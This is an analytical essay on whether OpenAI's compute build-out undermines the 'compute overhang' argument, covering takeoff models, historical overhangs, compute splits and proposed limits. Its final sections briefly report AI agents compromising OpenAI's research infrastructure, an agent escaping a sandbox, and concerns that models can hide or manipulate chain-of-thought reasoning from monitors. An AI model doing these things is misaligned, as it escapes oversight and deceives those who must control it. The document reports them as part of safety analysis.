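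Even when Lab B grows slowly, it is also worse in one respect, because it can move 8 gigawatts to new work at once and Lab A can move only 0.8. This matters most to people worried about how many copies of the first AGI could run in its first weeks. In 2023 Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten described an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher who built a detailed model of takeoff. Davidson imagined an AGI that took 10^32 operations and four months to train, and that needed 10^16 operations per second to run. A tenth of the computers that trained it could run about 100 million copies. A lab with ten times the computers could run ten times as many.

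Lab B would probably reach AGI sooner as well, since it uses ten times as much compute for research. In 2023, Altman accepted earlier AGI in exchange for a slower takeoff. In the example, Lab B gets the slower takeoff only in the middle column.

### What happened after pauses in other technologies

Nobody has paused AI development and then restarted it, so there is no direct evidence of how far a lab could jump afterward. AI Impacts expects labs to partly catch up after a restraint on training, but does not know by how much. At one extreme, they would immediately reach the point where they would have been without the restraint. At the other, they would resume progress at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause would leave them permanently two years behind.

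One way to think about this is to imagine a lab in 2018 with enough chips to train GPT-4. If it could have trained a model nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is most of what matters and catching up is easy. If its model would have been much worse, labs need the knowledge they gain along the way. In that case, Lab A would waste a good part of its 50-fold increase on training runs it did not yet know how to do. Lab B has more practice with large runs and would waste less, so the difference between their jumps would be smaller than the difference between 50-fold and 7.5-fold.

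AI Impacts was writing about limits on training. It excluded sudden increases in funding or falls in the price of compute, which could also let labs scale up quickly and are much closer to what OpenAI has been doing. It also pointed out that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, clearly do not create an overhang. That supports Byrnes's distinction between holding back research and holding back chip factories.

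Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the same group, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023, he went through several hundred graphs, mostly of costs and production, from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 technologies. He was looking for a steady trend, then a pause, then fast growth back to the old trend. The pause had to come from something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, and the fast growth had to come from better inputs, which for AI would mean better chips.

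The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before another pause. Heninger noted that few people put serious money into fast cars. With more at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

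Optical cables fit the pattern on the graph much better, but their pause had a technical cause. One new generation of cable needed three design changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also went through slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

Heninger also considered two cases of heavy regulation. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing in general kept improving. He could not find good data on costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its supporters say looser rules could make new reactors ten times cheaper, far short of the millionfold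 drop they would predict if the industry could catch up fully with its old trend.

He concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if it resumed at all. Governments rarely lift restrictions completely, and investors and skilled people leave a field they expect to stay restricted. AI companies also buy most of the world's AI chips, so chip makers would invest less if their main customers had to stop, whereas jet engine makers never depended on racing cars in that way.

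Readers suggested counterexamples, the most interesting of which was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime, and once the United States was at war it built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger found that the total tonnage of the US Navy seemed to show an overhang, and perhaps Italy's did too, but the other great powers' did not. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of ten. The size of a navy also depends mainly on how threatened a country feels, so the case is weak evidence about the technology. Another reader thought the best example was AI itself, since researchers have often set records by trying known methods on newer hardware.

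Heninger's search is useful evidence that a jump is not the normal result of a pause. The evidence is weaker than it seems from the number of graphs, because he did not say how many of them contained a pause with an outside cause. If only a few did, finding one partial jump among them would not show that jumps are rare.

Heninger's study also bears only indirectly on OpenAI's purchases. It looks at what happens when development of a technology stops while its inputs keep improving, whereas OpenAI is buying more of the main input. But Heninger's point about customers still applies. If chip makers would build less without the AI labs, spare chips would pile up more slowly during a delay than Altman's 2023 note implies. By the same reasoning, a lab that orders many chips leads chip makers to produce some they otherwise wouldn't have made.

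### How much room for growth is left

In February 2023 there was a lot of room to add computing power, as a reader of Altman's essay objected within days. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years from the end of 2023. If AGI had arrived at the start of that period, OpenAI would have resembled Lab A.

This weakens the 2023 note but gives OpenAI a better defense of its later build-out. The company has since used some of the room for compute to grow, and if little is left, it now resembles Lab B.

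Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, thinks the room for rapid growth in AI compute is running out. His *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains why compute could grow so fast after ChatGPT. Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories can switch to new designs easily, so AI companies could grow by taking over existing capacity. Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022 and now doubles every seven months. At that pace since 2022, it would have grown only about 170-fold by the spring of 2026, so if both figures are right, growth was considerably faster at first.

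AI can take over other industries' chipmaking capacity only once. Newman reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, after which compute could not keep growing at the current rate. Memory may run short sooner. He cites an analyst who expects AI to take more than half of all memory chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, but more than 90% of both the high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory together. AI could still increase its use of logic chips to up to about eight times the 2025 level by taking over production from phones and computers, but it needs new factories for nearly all of its extra memory and packaging. Packaging capacity rose about 2.6-fold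 during 2024 and a little under twofold during 2025, which is fast for a manufacturing industry but far below tenfold.

Bigger projects take longer to build. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a lab has to wait at each level of investment.

| Investment in compute | What the lab waits for | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Nothing, since it can rent chips | Almost none |
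| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing by a factor of 2.2 a year in dollar terms, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Edelman and Ho expected the longer waits to delay it until about 2035.

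The slowdown had not reached OpenAI by 2026, when its spending on cloud compute roughly tripled. Edelman and Ho had assumed that investors would wait to see the returns on one stage before paying for the next, but OpenAI and its partners made commitments years ahead. Edelman and Ho also acknowledged that companies can sometimes build much faster, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

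OpenAI can also grow by taking a larger share of the compute that exists. By Epoch AI's figures, it would have had about seven to ten times as much compute at the end of 2025 if it had rented all the world's working AI compute. The room for this kind of growth is also shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

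After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. To keep up fourfold growth, investment in AI hardware would then have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

There are signs that the supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly. According to figures that Parekh relays, the bank JPMorgan expected in June 2026 that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips that year, up 61% from 10.1 million in 2025, and 23.3 million in 2027, up another 43%. Computing power will grow faster than the number of chips, because each generation is more powerful.

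So OpenAI is somewhere between the two labs in the example. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again in 2026. Combined with the example's fivefold gain from moving chips, that would allow a 20-fold rise within a year of AGI. If OpenAI could grow only as fast as the world's total, at about threefold, the rise would be somewhat smaller, at 15-fold. Growth would have to slow much more sharply for the rise to fall to Lab B's 7.5-fold.

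AGI could also remove some of these limits. Edelman and Ho mention that robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project design. Epoch AI's condition for continued fourfold growth is that AI makes the economy grow much faster, which is roughly what many people expect AGI to do. If they are right, a lab with little room to add compute just before AGI might have plenty soon afterward, and building early would have gained it little.

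### The 2026 shortage and what it shows

In 2023, when AI chips were already hard to get, a critic of the overhang argument called the shortage very strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump. The critic reasoned that AI needs hardware, factories, skilled people and money, and that a pause would slow investment in all of them. With chips already scarce, the critic found it hard to see how a pause would create a surplus large enough to remove every obstacle at once.

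A reader replied that a shortage should, if anything, make a jump more likely. Nvidia would release several better generations of chips during a pause, so far more compute would be available by the end. The reader imagined a three-year pause in which each dollar buys four times as much computing every year, algorithms improve just as fast, and the largest budgets double annually. Hardware and algorithms would each improve 64-fold and budgets would grow eightfold, so the next training run would be equivalent to one about 32,000 times larger than the last one before the pause.

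That figure is far too high. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, or 2.2-fold over three years. Using that rate lowers the total to about 1,100. It would fall further if chip makers and investors cut back during the pause, as the critic expected. But a ban on only the largest training runs would still let labs buy chips to serve their customers and improve their algorithms, so much of the increase would remain.

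The shortage worsened in the first half of 2026. According to Second Thoughts, the cost of renting H100 chips, then four years old, began to rise sharply, even though chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. Anthropic and other companies tightened usage limits. The main cause was AI agents, which can work for hours on one request. Some engineers run many at once and use more AI in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year.

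In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla tried to measure the gap between supply and demand for AI compute. They estimated how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI compute, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and adjusted the result using 111 real tests of a very similar model. They found that the chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens, or pieces of words, per second. The lower figure is for requests with very long inputs, which are common when agents write software.

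Emberson and Sevilla estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand estimate is much less certain because it is based on the total amount of text that Google and other providers process, without information about the size of their models. They also found that the chips they studied could have handled all of the world's current use for requests of short or medium length. The general shortage they described was therefore a forecast, although they thought a shortage might already have begun for long requests.

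By the autumn the market for rented chips had loosened. Rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by the Chinese site 凤凰网 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut its rents for small groups of chips by up to about 35%, and Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly looking for others to take over servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

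SemiAnalysis did not think demand had weakened. For most of 2026, buyers had locked up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, which left few for shorter rentals and distorted prices. More than 600 megawatts are now on the way from Nvidia's partners, SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, and new US export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. Musk said rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising sharply and only small clusters had become cheaper. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, the large clusters most useful for training are still scarce.

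The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes the new supply as "a sudden overhang". Unrented chips are the simplest kind of spare compute, because they can be used without stopping other work. They seem to be few compared with the chips in use.

A shortage shows that most chips are busy. It also shows that supply cannot grow fast enough to meet demand at current prices, which is some evidence of limited room for growth. But labs might still be able to move their chips quickly to other work. In the example, the 8 gigawatts that Lab B uses to serve customers could be running at full capacity on the day AGI arrives, and the lab could still reassign them. It would lose revenue and break promises to customers, but a lab that had just built AGI might well accept both. A shortage also limits a single rich lab less than it limits the industry, because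 that lab can outbid the others.

SpaceX was trying to make a change of this kind in December 2026. Musk offered to rent chips from others to run its Grok models for customers, so that SpaceX could train models on all the compute in its Colossus 2 data center that it had not rented out. He wanted only GB300 chips that were already switched on. SpaceX could also get back some of the chips it leases to Anthropic, Google and others, since Parekh reports that either side can end those leases with 90 days' notice. A company in this position can shift compute between serving customers and making models within a few months.

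### How much faster more compute makes AI progress

A 50-fold rise in compute is dangerous only if it makes AI much more capable. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how closely the two are connected. They measured capability by "time horizon", a metric from the research organization METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

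They assumed that time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find over time. If research compute grows steadily under these assumptions, algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate too. The result is a simple formula:

growth of time horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth of research compute

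Here *e* is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when compute for experiments rises by 1%. Since both are constant, halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether *e* is constant. Each family has models of several sizes, trained in much the same way. A single value of *e*, about 0.45, accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, and for 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. There were only 30 data points, and the gains seemed to shrink somewhat for the largest models.

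Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than it otherwise would. The delays would be longer if the gains from compute shrink as models get larger. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the 2025 forecast, so the slowdown may come later than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

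The formula can also be applied to the invented example. The estimate of *r* for OpenAI is about 0.95, which means time horizon eventually rises nearly in proportion to compute. Lab A's 50-fold increase would make its time horizon about 32 times longer, and Lab B's 7.5-fold increase would make its own about 6 times longer. Either would be a huge change in a year or two. These figures are rough, since they extend a trend well beyond the data and allow no time for the research itself.

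Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model, which is its biggest weakness for the question of takeoff. Only compute improves algorithms in this model, so a million AI researchers would make no difference without more chips. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers and find that halving the growth of compute would slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and AGI could multiply the number of researchers by far more.

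Davidson's takeoff model includes AI researchers and has a setting for how far a shortage of one input, such as compute, holds back the others. Davidson chose −0.5, based on the parts of the economy he thought most similar. At that value, a shortage has a strong effect, but AI still speeds up research a great deal. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and from AGI to superintelligence in 1 to 12 months. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the model has more than sixty settings, many of them guesses. The explosive growth disappears if the model is set so that a shortage holds research back almost completely.

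The table below uses these models' formulas to compare what would happen if AGI gave a lab 100 times as many researchers, first without and then with the fivefold increase in research compute from moving chips. Davidson's value assumes that researchers and compute matter equally at the start.

| Assumption | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With 5 times the compute as well |
|---|---|---|
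| Only compute matters (main model of Whitfill and colleagues) | No change | 5 times |
| Compute strongly limits research (Davidson's value) | 3.3 times | 13 times |
| Researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute (appendix of Whitfill and colleagues) | 22 times | 37 times |

Moving chips multiplies research effort by five in the top row, by four in the middle row and by only 1.7 in the bottom row. A large stock of chips that a lab can reassign would therefore speed up takeoff most if compute is what holds AI research back. In that case, Altman was right in 2023 that scarce chips would slow takeoff. If AI researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute, takeoff will be fast even at a lab that never built much. The stock of chips would still matter somewhat, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers.

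## How much of the compute goes into making new models

The limit OpenAI suggested in 2023 would have applied only to compute "used for creating new models", so the build-out could fit it if most of the new capacity served customers. But OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on making models in 2024 and about half in 2025, and it planned to spend almost two-thirds in 2026.

### The split from 2024 to 2026

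OpenAI does not publish how it divides its compute between making new models and running existing ones, so estimates depend mostly on leaked figures. For 2024, Epoch AI used documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which brings the full cost of research compute, including training, to $5 billion. If it was four years, the total would be $7 billion. The documents also relied on a projection for the last quarter, and the inference figure probably leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

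Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final training runs, the ones that directly produced a released model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost anywhere from about $130 million to $1.2 billion, so the estimate is rough. The central estimate for all final runs was about $500 million, or 9.6% of research compute spending. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had recently gone public, with final runs making up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

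Estimates for 2025 differ more. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts inference at about 40% of OpenAI's compute. It also calculates, from OpenAI's gross margin of 33% on $13.1 billion of revenue, that the company spent about $8.8 billion on inference. That is 54% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI is thought to have spent on cloud compute that year. In September 2026, Epoch AI described the split as roughly even.

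OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a larger share for research. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and booked $10.6 billion of that as research and development and $6 billion as cost of revenue. These payments may cover more than compute, since Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, and they exclude compute bought from other suppliers. Together, the sources suggest that research used between 45% and just over 60% of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

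Only forecasts are available for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Internal forecasts from early 2026 put training at $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. "Training" here probably includes experiments, because the forecasts divide the whole compute bill between training models and running them (inference). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which brings the total to $46.1 billion, roughly in line with Brockman's figure.

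| | Total compute spending | Making models | Running models | Share for making models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $7.5 billion to $10.6 billion | About $8.8 billion | 45% to just over 60% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $50 billion | $32 billion | $14.1 billion | About 64% |
| Through 2030 (forecast) | $665 billion | Almost $440 billion | About $225 billion | About 66% |

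The rows do not all add up, because the figures come from different sources.

OpenAI's suggestion was about growth, so the growth of research compute matters more than its share. In 2025, serving customers accounted for more than half of the increase in compute spending. If the shares of spending also apply to chips, research compute still roughly tripled, from 74% of 386,000 H100-equivalents to half of 1.74 million. In 2026, research should take about two-thirds of the increase, and spending on it should at least triple. An agreement that let each lab no more than double its research compute every year would have constrained OpenAI in both years, even if the agreement excluded chips that served customers.

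OpenAI expected slower growth after that. In its early 2026 forecast, spending on training doubles to about $65 billion in 2027, then averages about $114 billion a year until 2030. But the forecast may already be out of date. OpenAI has raised its plan to $856 billion, according to Stan, and if the proportions stayed the same, about $570 billion of that would go into making models. Customers might also use more compute than planned, since Stan puts OpenAI's 2026 revenue at about $36 billion, compared with $30 billion in the forecast.

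### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

A simpler agreement could limit only the largest training runs. OpenAI's own models show how much that would miss.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but its final training run very likely used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This broke a pattern, because each whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had kept to it, the first stage of its training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

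That first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, and extra post-training became much more useful. Epoch AI estimated, very roughly, that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches an older one with $200 million of pretraining.

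OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for the necessary experiments. Training a smaller model was faster, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was growing. Under a limit on the largest run, OpenAI's compute use would therefore have counted as falling even as it used more to make a better model.

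Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the fall, because developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the whole run, and because OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. The forecast seems to have been right. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The number of operations can't be calculated from the number of chips alone, because it also depends on how long the run lasted and how busy the chips were.

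Altman told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of plans for further growth, with 400,000 GPUs to be brought online for what comes after Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026).

### Running models in order to make models

Much of the work of making a model now consists of running models, so a limit that counted training but not inference would miss that work.

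Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of inference being used to train a model rather than to serve customers, because the model makes many attempts at each task. Denain and Wu call this stage "inference-heavy" and assume that it uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. Other models may also supervise the training. According to Axios, Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models did a significant part of this supervision.

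Synthetic data poses a similar problem. If a large model writes the training material for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to run the large one, or even to train it. Epoch AI cites this as a reason training compute is hard to measure.

OpenAI's researchers also use a lot of inference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organization, whereas before June they had done less work in total than the humans. The dollar figures imply at least $235 million of inference a year for every 1,000 people in the organization, assuming 250 working days. That is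 still small compared with OpenAI's projected $14.1 billion for inference, but usage is rising quickly.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 forecast that is part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and 5% to 10% for running AI researchers. Final training runs and serving customers will each take about 20%. A rule that exempted all inference would exempt about half of that company's compute, and more than half of the exempt compute would be helping to make new models.

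Serving customers can also help a company make new models, because it can learn from their conversations what to improve. It can even help a rival make models. Denain and Wu relate Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own. The compute Anthropic used for those exchanges was all for inference.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

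In the same September post, OpenAI published a rare measurement of how a lab uses its research chips when it can't use them as planned. On 20 July 2026, it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a training service, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have cyber capabilities that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical, and the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments.

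The following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the GPUs fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of GPUs fell by about 2%.

OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls are introduced, and that researchers will find other uses for it. The company had also heard from staff who had found such uses. It suggested that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute once a control applies to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reaches a more critical conclusion, that "the compute moved rather than stopped".

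Both readings are reasonable, but the measurement is narrow. OpenAI counted only "the analyzed RL workloads", the reinforcement learning jobs it had chosen to study, so the figures leave out pretraining. It published percentages but not numbers of GPUs. The comparison covers one week, when some teams may still have been recovering from the July restrictions, so other models' allocation might have risen anyway. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements.

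The figures also don't measure how much the restriction slowed research. If Astra was the most useful model to work on, the same GPUs probably achieved less elsewhere. OpenAI wanted to put Astra in a safer environment, not to reduce total compute, and a restriction can do that even if researchers use the freed GPUs for something else. The evidence is much stronger against restricting one model to slow a whole lab than against restricting it to make work on that model safer.

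### Moving chips from customers to research

The August figures cover only GPUs that were already used for research, so they provide no evidence about a lab taking chips away from customers to make stronger models. That move matters most for the overhang argument.

There is some evidence that this would be harder. In 2025, when demand for ChatGPT and other services exceeded expectations, OpenAI bought extra capacity at short notice and higher prices, according to The Decoder. It evidently preferred that to taking all the chips it needed from research. Some of its hardware may also be better suited to either training models or running services. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI trains frontier models on "premium hardware" and runs high-volume services on cheaper infrastructure, although SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the cheaper infrastructure might use the same top GPUs.

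Free users would be the easiest to cut off, because they do not pay. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users account for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending, or about $4 billion in 2025. Moving the chips that serve them to research would have raised research compute by roughly 40% to 50%.

Moving all the chips that serve customers to research would have about doubled OpenAI's research compute in 2025. With the split planned for 2026, it would raise research compute only about 1.6-fold. In the example of Lab A and Lab B, the rise is fivefold because the labs use only a fifth of their compute for making models. If OpenAI could also quadruple its total compute within a year of AGI, its research compute would rise about sixfold, compared with 20-fold for labs that start at a fifth.

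This makes the later jump look smaller, which helps OpenAI's defenders, but it also weakens their other defense. OpenAI has relatively little compute to shift away from customers because it already uses so much to make models, and the 2023 suggestion would have limited that use.

A lab could also concentrate its research compute on fewer runs. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's whole compute budget in 2024, so a lab with the same split could in principle use 14 times as much compute on them without renting more chips. But it would have to give up the experiments it uses to decide what to train.

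### What a limit would have to count

A limit on model-making compute would have to cover everything a lab's research organization uses, including experiments, synthetic data and research agents, and apply to all models combined. Otherwise the lab could do what OpenAI's researchers did in August and move its chips to whatever the limit left out.

The effect of a limit would also depend on the unit it used. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a count of arithmetic operations would understate how much chip time experiments take. A limit in dollars would loosen as chips improved. Chip-hours, adjusted for the power of each chip, would avoid both problems.

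Inspectors can estimate a data center's total capacity from its electricity supply, but they would need the lab's own records to know who ran each job and why. OpenAI evidently keeps some of these records, since it has sorted its reinforcement learning by model class. But the lab decides how to label its jobs, and it would have a reason to label research as work for customers. An agreement could deal with this by counting every chip-hour as research unless the lab showed that an outside customer had used it.

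Safety work would be a harder case. Monitoring for safety adds about 20% to OpenAI's compute use, according to The Next Web, and Brockman said much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment. Counting this work toward a limit would give labs a reason to do less of it, while exempting it would encourage them to relabel other research as safety. Safety research and other research overlap, since training a model to do what users intend also makes it a better product.

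A limit on total compute would avoid most of these disputes and be easier for outsiders to check. But it would also restrict how many customers a lab could serve and how many data centers it could use, and OpenAI did not propose those restrictions in 2023.

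## Whether OpenAI still supports limits

The simplest defense of OpenAI's purchases is that limits were not yet due. In February 2023 the company wrote only that an agreement to limit compute growth might become important "at some point". On this reading, it could buy as many chips as it liked before then, and use any number of them for research, without contradicting that statement.

That is a fair reading of the sentence, but it would excuse any amount of buying, because the sentence lets OpenAI decide when that point has come. A better test of whether the company took limits seriously is what it did to define that point or prepare an agreement.

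### Little movement from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI developed the idea once, in its May 2023 proposal for a yearly cap on capability growth and an international inspectorate, which had no trigger either. In November 2025, ten months after announcing Stargate, OpenAI still treated slowing down as a question for later study. It wrote that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI got closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It also wanted the leading labs to agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce racing, and gave shared tests of how well people can control AI as an example.

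OpenAI did set another kind of trigger in its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards when a model shows dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking. But those rules apply to OpenAI's own models and don't address the growth of compute.

OpenAI does not appear to have asked its rivals for a compute agreement in these years. It may have expected them to refuse, and competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk violating competition law. On the conditional reading, OpenAI therefore did not break a promise, but there is little evidence that anyone at the company was working to meet the condition.

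### The July letter and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134. Pachocki was one of them. OpenAI's own statement that month was more cautious and still put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

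Also in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped labs would often slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards.

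Pachocki's main worry was monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. According to The Next Web, this works only if training does not reward or punish what the model writes there, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki thought the method was becoming less useful because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can reason more without writing anything down.

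In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This goes further than the 2023 essay, in which OpenAI offered to limit compute growth only as part of an agreement. "As needed" still leaves the timing to OpenAI, much as "at some point" did in the essay. Pachocki also called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and for rules requiring labs to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

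Later in September, an AI agent escaped from a sandbox meant to seal it off from other computers, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but Constantin doesn't say how long it lasted or estimate the cost. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and trained a stronger model that it kept internal, so the delay was probably not very long.

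The pauses are better evidence than the essays, because OpenAI stopped valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But they are weaker evidence that OpenAI supports a general limit, because it was responding to security failures both times and neither pause affected its chip orders.

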